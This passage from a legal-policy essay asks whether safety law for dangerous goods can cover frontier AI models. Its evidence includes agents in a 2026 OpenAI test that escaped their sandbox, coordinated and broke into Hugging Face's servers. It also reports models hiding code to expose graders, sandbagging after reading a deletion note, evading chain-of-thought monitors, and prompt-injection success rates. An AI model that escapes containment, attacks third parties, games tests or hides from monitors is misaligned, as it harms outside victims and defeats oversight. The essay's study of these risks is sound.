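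*VanDerStok* shows that agencies can still extend old laws to new products by interpretation, despite these decisions. Nine months after *Loper Bright*, the majority upheld a rule that applied a 1968 law to a new product, and it did not mention the major-questions doctrine. The product closely resembled the guns that the law already regulated, and the rule imposed duties that gun dealers had followed for half a century. An agency that used an old statute to license the release of every frontier AI model would be in a much weaker position, because it would be claiming a large new power over an important industry with no settled practice to support it. It would probably need to show that Congress had clearly granted that power.

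Companies can still challenge extensions that have been in place for many years. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), decided three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for challenging a federal regulation runs from when the rule first injures the challenger. A new company can therefore challenge a rule that an agency made decades ago. Court decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent, so the extensions most open to challenge are those that no court ever reviewed.

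## Which risk features do frontier models share with regulated goods?

Anyone who wants to extend an old safety law to frontier models, in court or in a legislature, has to show that the reasons behind the law apply to models too. Six reasons recur in existing regimes, and familiar goods illustrate each of them:

- Buyers cannot judge the danger. Mrs Thomas's husband could not tell that the druggist's "dandelion" was belladonna.
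- Makers know more than anyone else. A chemical company knows its own substance best, so REACH makes it supply the data.
- Harm falls on third parties, such as the paper company's neighbour in *Losee v. Clute*, the boiler case.
- Harm can be severe or irreversible, as with explosives and nerve agents.
- The item can escape containment, as an engineered salmon or a laboratory virus can.
- One item serves good and bad ends. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate on their fields and terrorists have made bombs from it, so many governments restrict who may buy it.

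Few regulated goods have all six features. Supporters of the analogy can cite evidence from 2025 and 2026 that frontier models have each one, although for some features nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that make the models.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence for escape and for harm to third parties comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can work through a long task by itself.

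OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the company meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

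Agents that were stuck on these tasks left messages for one another in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

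METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI published extracts from the agents' written reasoning. In some, an agent noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway, while a few other agents declined to join.

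Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. Its staff had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside investigators. The intrusion harmed a company that had no part in the test, though it did far less harm than an exploding boiler can.

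The breach is well evidenced because the victim and the developer described it separately. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's account matches on the essentials. The cause is less settled. OpenAI considers the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary cause. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they could already produce the flags but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI also describes this motive, so the two organizations differ mostly in emphasis.

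The boiler is the closest regulated good on third-party harm, because an owner runs it for his own purposes at his neighbours' risk. On escape, a laboratory virus is a better comparison than a drum of acid, because acid does not search for a weak point in its container. The virus comparison is still imperfect, because OpenAI's account describes agents attacking other companies over the internet but does not describe any copy of the research model leaving OpenAI. The company could therefore stop the agents by ending their runs, whereas a laboratory cannot recall an escaped virus.

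The breach also supports an analogy to dangerous-goods law more than one to product-safety law. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the harm occurred during testing, so duties that begin when a firm places a product on the market would have come too late. Rules on storing and handling dangerous goods apply before any sale, as do rules for laboratories that keep dangerous microbes.

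There is some evidence that such escapes are unlikely in normal use. OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. It also built simulated tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding tempting targets that the agents had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after those targets in 56% of tests, and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In a different test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, all of which Anthropic (2026) rated as low in severity.

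These results are encouraging, but they come from developers testing their own models in situations they designed themselves. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models' unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

### What makers and buyers know

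For two months before the attack, OpenAI had signs of trouble that Hugging Face, which bore the consequences, could not see. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

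Outside investigators depended on OpenAI too. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, chose which dates they would examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report points out. But the records were so long that METR had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

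There is therefore good evidence that makers know more than outsiders, some of it from admissions that were embarrassing for OpenAI. In this respect a model resembles an industrial chemical, whose producer holds most of the test data. But a chemical company that has run a toxicity study normally knows the result. OpenAI held the agents' messages, yet the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp that a message board existed or what it meant. A duty to hand over data, like the one in REACH, might have given a regulator a mass of logs that nobody had properly read.

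Developers may also find it harder to learn about their models in future. They often monitor a model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

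A customer with hosted access sees a model's answers but not its weaknesses, some of which appear only under attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page. A model that reads the page on a customer's behalf then follows them. Gray Swan, a security company, developed a test for this weakness with British and American government institutes. On that test, Anthropic reports that an attacker who had 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against the later Haiku 5.5. Someone who used both models to sort email would probably notice no difference in safety until an attack came.

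The nearest comparison is an electrical appliance with poor insulation, which works normally until it gives someone a shock. Anthropic ran this test on its own models, but people outside the company helped design it, and it has also been run on other developers' models. The evidence is therefore better than a developer's unsupported assurance.

### How severe the harm could be

Claims about severity rely much more heavily on developers. OpenAI sorts its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote itself. A model reaches the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

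On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level, and two days later it released the model with added protections. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's evidence came from standard tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert-led work, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. These are strong results if they are accurate, and OpenAI accepted delays to parts of Astra's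 development and limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities because of its conclusion. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the evidence and made the decision, although the UK AI Security Institute has separately tested how well models attack networks.

The Critical level, like the classes for explosives, describes a hazard and leaves out the safeguards that reduce the risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk models past their restrictions, Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. Like OpenAI, chemical companies often classify their own substances, but they apply criteria set by public authorities, and a regulator can check the result against those criteria.

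Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 and added automatic filters to block that kind of help. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. In tests with experts, Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

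The CB-1 classification is a precaution, not a finding that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 5.5. Anthropic calls its approach conservative, and wrote of its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. The CB-2 finding is also hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and highlighted how much that conclusion depended on evaluations that required a lot of human work.

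*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful public experiment on this question, which found much less than the classifications might suggest. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no technical instruction. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

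The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks in sequence, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows cell handling more clearly than text does. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have recognised the mistakes. Over the eight weeks, people with the models lost some confidence in them, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

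AI may still have helped participants in the trial. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

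The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, more than a year before Opus 5.5, and most participants were undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, whereas CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background. But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA work. It therefore does not refute Anthropic's classification, but it does show that a high score on written biology questions is weak evidence of what a person can do at a laboratory bench. No comparable trial has yet shown a large effect.

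A lawmaker might still act on this evidence, because even a small increase in the chance of an epidemic could matter more than a large increase in minor injuries. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the size of the possible harm and on developers' judgement that models contribute to it. The comparison with explosives is stronger for cyber attacks than for biology, because the cyber tests involve working attacks on real software.

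The evidence on irreversible harm is mixed. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its credentials, but it could not undo the exposure of private evaluation data that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied into a public dataset. Published weights also cannot be recalled, and OpenAI expects openly available models to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If that forecast is right, publishing such a model would be like publishing the plans for a weapon.

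### Good and bad uses of the same model

Hugging Face ran into the dual-use problem while investigating the breach. Its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading hosted AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker sending the same malicious code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers.

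Biologists have had similar trouble. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all questions about biology to a less capable model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The company accepted that this would cause many false alarms, and later loosened the restriction.

Of the six features, dual use has the strongest evidence after the breach itself. Developers have described it, a victim of an attack has suffered from it, and ordinary users have complained about the resulting restrictions. Another example comes from one of Astra's tests, in which it used two previously unknown software flaws that a criminal could also have used. OpenAI is reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers so that they can fix them.

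The closest regulated good is ammonium nitrate, although a general-purpose model has far more uses than a fertiliser. A dealer can ask why a customer without a farm wants a tonne of the chemical. AI developers have begun to sort their customers in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers Mythos mainly through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

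## Which differences between models and goods weaken the analogy?

A frontier model can share all six of these features with regulated goods and still fit badly into laws written for those goods. Some differences put a model outside the scope of an existing rule. Others leave inspectors without a workable test of safety, or make a regulator's remedy ineffective. Most of these objections can be reasonably answered, but an answer that works for one branch of safety law often fails for another.

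Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave an early list of the differences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). A model may have dangerous capabilities that nobody expected or noticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public can use the model, and capabilities spread quickly to criminals and hostile governments. They thought that no model deployed at the time posed severe risks to public safety, and they didn't see these problems as a reason to abandon familiar kinds of regulation. They wanted rules for a model's whole life, from development onwards, and discussed licensing as one way to enforce them.

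### No single intended purpose

Many safety tests assess a product for the use its maker intends. Crash tests, for example, imitate common road accidents. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues contrast cars with general-purpose models, which many researchers call "taskless" because developers do not build them for a particular application. If regulators don't know what people will do with a model, they don't know which accidents to imitate, so this kind of test is harder to design. It can also be unclear whether a law covers the model at all, because the scope of some statutes, especially in the EU, depends on a product's intended purpose.

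*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank AEI, recommends regulating specific applications case by case. That could work for a medical chatbot, whose maker has chosen a purpose. It does not help when someone asks a general model to write attack software, because no application-specific rule covers that conversation.

A better answer comes from how the law treats household chemicals. Bleach whitens laundry and disinfects drains, but it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with acid. Dangerous-goods law classifies it by its properties, whatever the customer intends to do with it. A regulator could likewise list a few dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-protected computers, and test every frontier model for them. The list would be incomplete because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, nobody can test a model for everything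 it might be able to do. But the hazard classes for chemicals were also incomplete, and committees have added to them.

Medicines are a weaker precedent for regulating products with many uses. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the FDA never considered, so approval for one purpose can coexist with many other uses. But the drug has still been tested for at least one purpose, and a trained doctor decides whether the new use is sensible. When members of the public use a chatbot, no comparable professional makes that decision.

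### Danger depends on the user and on society's defences

A model that can explain virology is dangerous only if the person asking wants to cause harm and has the means to do it, whereas acid burns whoever touches it. Guha and colleagues make this point about biological weapons, in response to a widely reported 2023 study which claimed that language models could help people with little training to start a pandemic. They found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. They compare the alarm to commentators' fears in 2010 that amateurs would use synthetic biology to make weapons. A later study of those amateurs found that most were still learning the basics.

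This is mainly an objection to the test, because a hazard class is supposed to describe the item alone. Society's defences complicate the test further, because the ability to find software flaws is less useful to attackers once the owners have fixed them. The same model could therefore be very dangerous when new and fairly harmless a few years later, without any change to its weights.

Governments have faced this problem with dangerous goods before, which is why they restrict who may buy ammonium nitrate as well as classifying it. Regulators can also revise a classification as defences improve, much as the UN committee revises its list of dangerous goods. Guha and colleagues' argument is stronger for biology, where Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives it some support, than for cyber attacks. Someone who uses a model to break into a server needs no laboratory or raw materials.

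Product rules usually divide responsibility between a developer who advertises a purpose and a user who follows or ignores it. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues that AI agents will disrupt this division, because an agent may act for many people at once, follow instructions too vague for it to count as anyone's proxy, or go rogue. If so, a regulator or court may not know whom to hold responsible, which weakens the remedy.

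His argument is persuasive about users but less so about developers. No customer told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but once investigators had traced the agents, it was clear that OpenAI was running them. Public safety law can put duties directly on the company. This is harder when an unknown person runs an agent on a copy of published weights.

### The capability that harms is the one that helps

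Developers often cannot remove a model's dangerous capabilities without also removing useful ones, whereas a circular saw with a guard over its blade still cuts wood. Leicht observes that the general knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to a dangerous criminal. This makes ordering a redesign a weaker remedy. It also weakens the test for whether a model is safe, because "safe" cannot mean incapable of harm.

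Leicht's larger complaint is that product rules compare AI only with existing technology. Regulators ask whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, or whether e-cigarettes are healthier than ordinary ones. These questions are sensible when the new product does the same job as the old one. But Leicht expects AI to make some things much better and others worse, and argues that product rules offer no way to weigh the gains against the losses. People who worry about scams, pathogens or lost jobs will each ask for restrictions in their own field, while few people will naturally defend the wider benefits. He would rather regulate inputs, including the companies that develop models.

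Some laws do work as Leicht describes. A firm that carelessly injures one customer cannot reduce the damages by proving that it helped a thousand others. But he overstates the problem. As Guha and colleagues note, the EPA weighs costs and benefits in detail before it registers a pesticide, and a pesticide has to be poisonous to something to work. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that damage healthy cells, because untreated cancer is worse.

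The remaining difficulty is that these agencies weigh benefits one use at a time. It is much harder to add up what a general-purpose model does for pupils, programmers and biologists, and then subtract a small and uncertain chance of an epidemic. An agency could avoid part of this calculation by regulating access. Developers already offer the public a restricted version of a model and vetted specialists a fuller one. This no longer works once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who has them can train the restrictions away.

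Leicht also argues that product rules miss harms that build up across many products. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and a regulator who reviewed each one before release would probably have approved them all. Other safety laws do address cumulative harm. For example, governments banned leaded petrol although no single tankful did measurable harm. But the bans took decades, so the example supports Leicht's warning at least as much as it weakens it.

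### Models change after testing

A kettle stays much the same after it passes a safety test in the factory, but a model can change in several ways after its developer has tested it. The developer may update it, and customers may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Users can also get new abilities from a model without changing its weights. Anderljung and colleagues note that telling a model to reason step by step considerably improved its answers. Connecting a model to a calculator or search engine had a similar effect. Users also find new faults. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early language model, one user discovered a nonsense word that made it malfunction.

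All this is evidence of the first of the three problems from 2023, that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Further evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents began leaving messages for one another. For the law, this means that a test result goes out of date.

Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough that the developer should have to apply for a new licence. If nearly every update requires one, the regulator will fall behind. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for a standard application, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. Even ten months is a long time for a developer that releases several models a year.

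The most useful reply also comes from the FDA, which had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022 and has begun to explore "Predetermined Change Control Plans". Under such a plan, a device's maker describes in its first application the updates it expects to make, and the FDA's approval then covers them. The plans allow only limited changes. For instance, a maker cannot move a device to a different group of patients without further review.

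Guha and colleagues reasonably doubt that this will transfer easily to frontier models. A device that reads X-rays has a known task, so its maker can promise that an update will not reduce its accuracy. An update to a general-purpose model may improve both its translations and its ability to attack computers. A regulator could instead require a new review whenever a dangerous capability rises by a set amount. That would exempt most updates, but it works only if someone can measure the capability.

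Fine-tuning and tools also raise the question of who is responsible. Safety law can treat a person who substantially alters a product as its maker, and could do the same for a company that fine-tunes a model. This works for businesses that sell the result openly, but does little about an anonymous person who fine-tunes published weights at home.

### Copies and recalls

Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing. In February of that year, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

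A recall cannot undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded. Car recalls depend partly on the owners, who want working brakes. A criminal who finds a model useful has no reason to delete it, and one remaining copy can be duplicated any number of times. This difference therefore defeats recall, the main remedy of product-safety law, although it does not affect the law's scope or test. Customs officers also cannot stop a download the way they can stop a drum of chemicals at the border.

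Keeping the weights private slows the spread of capabilities but does not stop it. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models. Anderljung and colleagues reported that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years. They also warned that thieves could steal a model before its release.

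Hosted access largely avoids the recall problem, because the provider can switch off a dangerous model for every customer at once. The main drawback is that businesses relying on the model suddenly lose it.

Published weights cannot be recalled, but the same is true of some ordinary goods, such as engineered salmon that escape. In a case about the salmon, the court expected the FDA to assess the effects of an escape before approving the fish. By the same reasoning, the law would rely almost entirely on a check before a developer publishes the weights. That check would have to be more reliable than most, because the regulator could not correct a mistake afterwards.

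### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (AI Impacts, 2023), Rick Korzekwa criticises proposals that assume AI does most of its harm after deployment. Under what he calls the product safety model, a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He argues that an advanced AI could do serious harm during development or testing, for example by exploiting a flaw in the computers that contain it or manipulating the people who work on it.

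In 2023 this was largely a prediction. OpenAI's agents later confirmed it at Hugging Face during a test, though on a far smaller scale than the catastrophe Korzekwa worries about. Leicht makes a similar point about models that a company uses only internally, which rules about products on sale do not cover.

The objection succeeds against any law whose duties begin when a firm places a product on the market. A model in a developer's own laboratory has not been sold to anybody, and an agency cannot easily interpret such a law to cover it. But Korzekwa admits that he is no expert on product-safety regulation, and safety law in general is less vulnerable to the objection than his title suggests. In the United States a company needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor or possess nuclear material, whether or not it sells anything. OSHA's general duty also applies inside laboratories, although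 it protects the employer's own workers and not the neighbours. A legislature that wants to cover AI before release can attach duties to training or internal use. Korzekwa thinks that rules resembling product safety may be part of a good system.

### Tests that a model can recognise or cheat

Korzekwa's other argument is more damaging to the analogy. He argues that nobody can yet establish whether a finished AI system is safe by examining it or watching it in tests. One of his examples is a computer simulation of evolution run by the researcher Charles Ofria. Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated any that reproduced faster. After a while, reproduction rates began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing whenever they met them.

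Chemists do not have this problem with flammable liquids, because transport rules class them partly by flash point and name the standard methods for measuring it. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines flash point as the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to form an ignitable mixture with air near its surface. As Lion's *What is Flash Point for a Flammable Liquid* describes, a technician heats the liquid slowly and periodically brings a small flame near it until there is a flash. An open cup gives a result a few degrees higher than a closed one. The closed cup is more accurate and reproducible, so a second laboratory should get nearly the same result.

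In June 2026, METR attempted a comparable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had from any other public model tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

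The result depends on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and more than 3,000 when they wear boots.

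A regulator could answer that the law often has to choose a convention. Transport rules specify which cup to use when measuring a flash point, and an AI rule could count cheating as failure. The resulting single figure would still have a wide margin of error and would depend on how much of the cheating the testers caught. Counting cheating as failure might also conceal the danger, because a model that breaks into the marking system fails the task as METR defines it but demonstrates a skill that a cyber regulator would want to know about.

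METR could still draw a useful conclusion from other test scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend in AI. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. But while anyone with the right apparatus can check a flash point without asking the manufacturer, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that they did not change its conclusions, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

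Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes safe behaviour harder to measure. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a stage of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. When o3 was tested on its conduct, the share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% at the start of this stage to 20.6% by the end. None of the training at this stage had used tests of that kind.

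On tests of ability, that suspicion stayed at zero. This matters because dangerous-goods law depends mainly on what a thing can do, while product-safety law also depends on how it will behave. Models can still distort the results of ability tests, though. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. In the version of this test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the released o3 misbehaved in only 10.8% of samples.

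*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) examines which safety claims still hold if a model behaves differently under test. It defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a regulator allows models to deceive users in at most 10% of cases, and a model passes because it deceives them in 5% of test cases. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the model deceives users in 25% of cases in ordinary use and should have failed.

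No average score can reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models, each facing an equal mix of test-like and ordinary conditions. One behaves perfectly in every test and badly in all ordinary use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. They get the same average score, however many times the tester repeats the exercise.

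A claim that a model *can* do something is easier to support, because one success proves it. A model that breaks into a protected server during a test has that ability even if it suspected it was being tested. Tests therefore support classing a model as hazardous much better than certifying it as safe.

Some ordinary products also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar check for AI models, in which an auditor gives a model the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings and compares its behaviour. They insist that the developer should not be the only one to decide what counts as realistic.

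The comparison with Volkswagen is helpful but incomplete. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could punish the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, and may learn to recognise new tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this problem measurable by estimating how well a model can tell tests from ordinary use and how easily models can spot a given test.

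The evidence is also mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. On one of the tests in OpenAI's post, misbehaviour ended close to its starting rate even as the model reasoned more about who might be watching. But the 2025 study found that o3's reasoning about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed this kind of reasoning.

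The evidence supports a weaker version of Korzekwa's claim. Tests of finished models are informative, but a good result is not enough to certify safety. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders cannot settle the matter with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. A chemist testing a flammable liquid has no similar reason to distrust a good result, because the liquid cannot learn to avoid detection.

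### Outputs may be speech

Unlike goods such as acid, models produce a lot of text, which may count as speech. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially skeptical of rules that require permission before someone speaks. The amendment may also protect software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether that reasoning extends to a model's answers, which no person wrote, or to its weights, which hardly anyone can read.

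The free-speech objection threatens remedies and licensing more than scope. A court might accept that a statute covers a model and still refuse to let an agency decide in advance which subjects the model's output may cover. The objection is strongest where the harm comes from information, such as instructions for making a poison. It is much weaker where an agent breaks into a server, because a tool for breaking in does not become speech just by containing words. Rules about protecting weights from theft or reporting accidents also have little to do with the content of a model's output. Regulators could therefore keep many of their powers even if courts gave that output strong protection.

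### Which differences do the most damage

The lack of reliable tests for models weakens the analogy most, because a legislature can rewrite a scope definition or choose a new remedy but cannot create a reliable test by passing a law. The problem arises whether an agency interprets an old statute to cover models or a parliament copies that statute's design into a new one. It also undermines several of the replies to other differences, because a list of hazardous capabilities, a new review after a major update and a check before publication all need trustworthy measurements. Regulators can compensate by restricting access when test results are unclear, but they will then sometimes restrict harmless models.

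Ease of copying ranks second. It makes the remedy useless for published or stolen weights, which redrafting the law cannot bring back, but it hardly matters for a hosted model that stays secure. Changes after testing rank third because a regulator can require further tests, although these cause delay and require staff.

Harm before release ranks next. It is a very serious obstacle for an agency whose statute covers only goods on the market, but a minor one for a legislature, which can make the duties start earlier. Free speech is harder to rank because its importance depends heavily on future court decisions. For now it ranks fifth, since it seriously constrains American rules about what models may say but only slightly constrains rules about security.

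The remaining differences weaken the analogy less, because familiar goods share them. Pesticides are useful because they are poisonous, the danger of ammonium nitrate depends on who buys it, and bleach has many purposes. The mixture of benefit and harm weakens the analogy most of these, since no agency has had to weigh so many uses at once. The lack of a single purpose matters least for the analogy to dangerous-goods law, which never relied on one, but it matters much more for product-safety statutes that do.

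## Do existing product-safety and dangerous-goods statutes already cover AI models?

A regulator can apply an existing statute to a frontier model only if the model falls within the statute's scope. That can depend on whether the model reaches people as a hosted chatbot, as downloadable weights, or through a product such as a talking toy. The toy is an ordinary shop-bought object, but the model it uses usually runs elsewhere. Bacon explains in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (2025) that these toys pick up a child's words with a microphone, connect over WiFi to a large language model, and speak the reply.

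Product-safety law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom covers a toy that contains an AI model. It is less clear whether consumer-product statutes cover a chatbot or model weights, and the main statutes on dangerous substances cover neither.

### "Consumer product" in the United States

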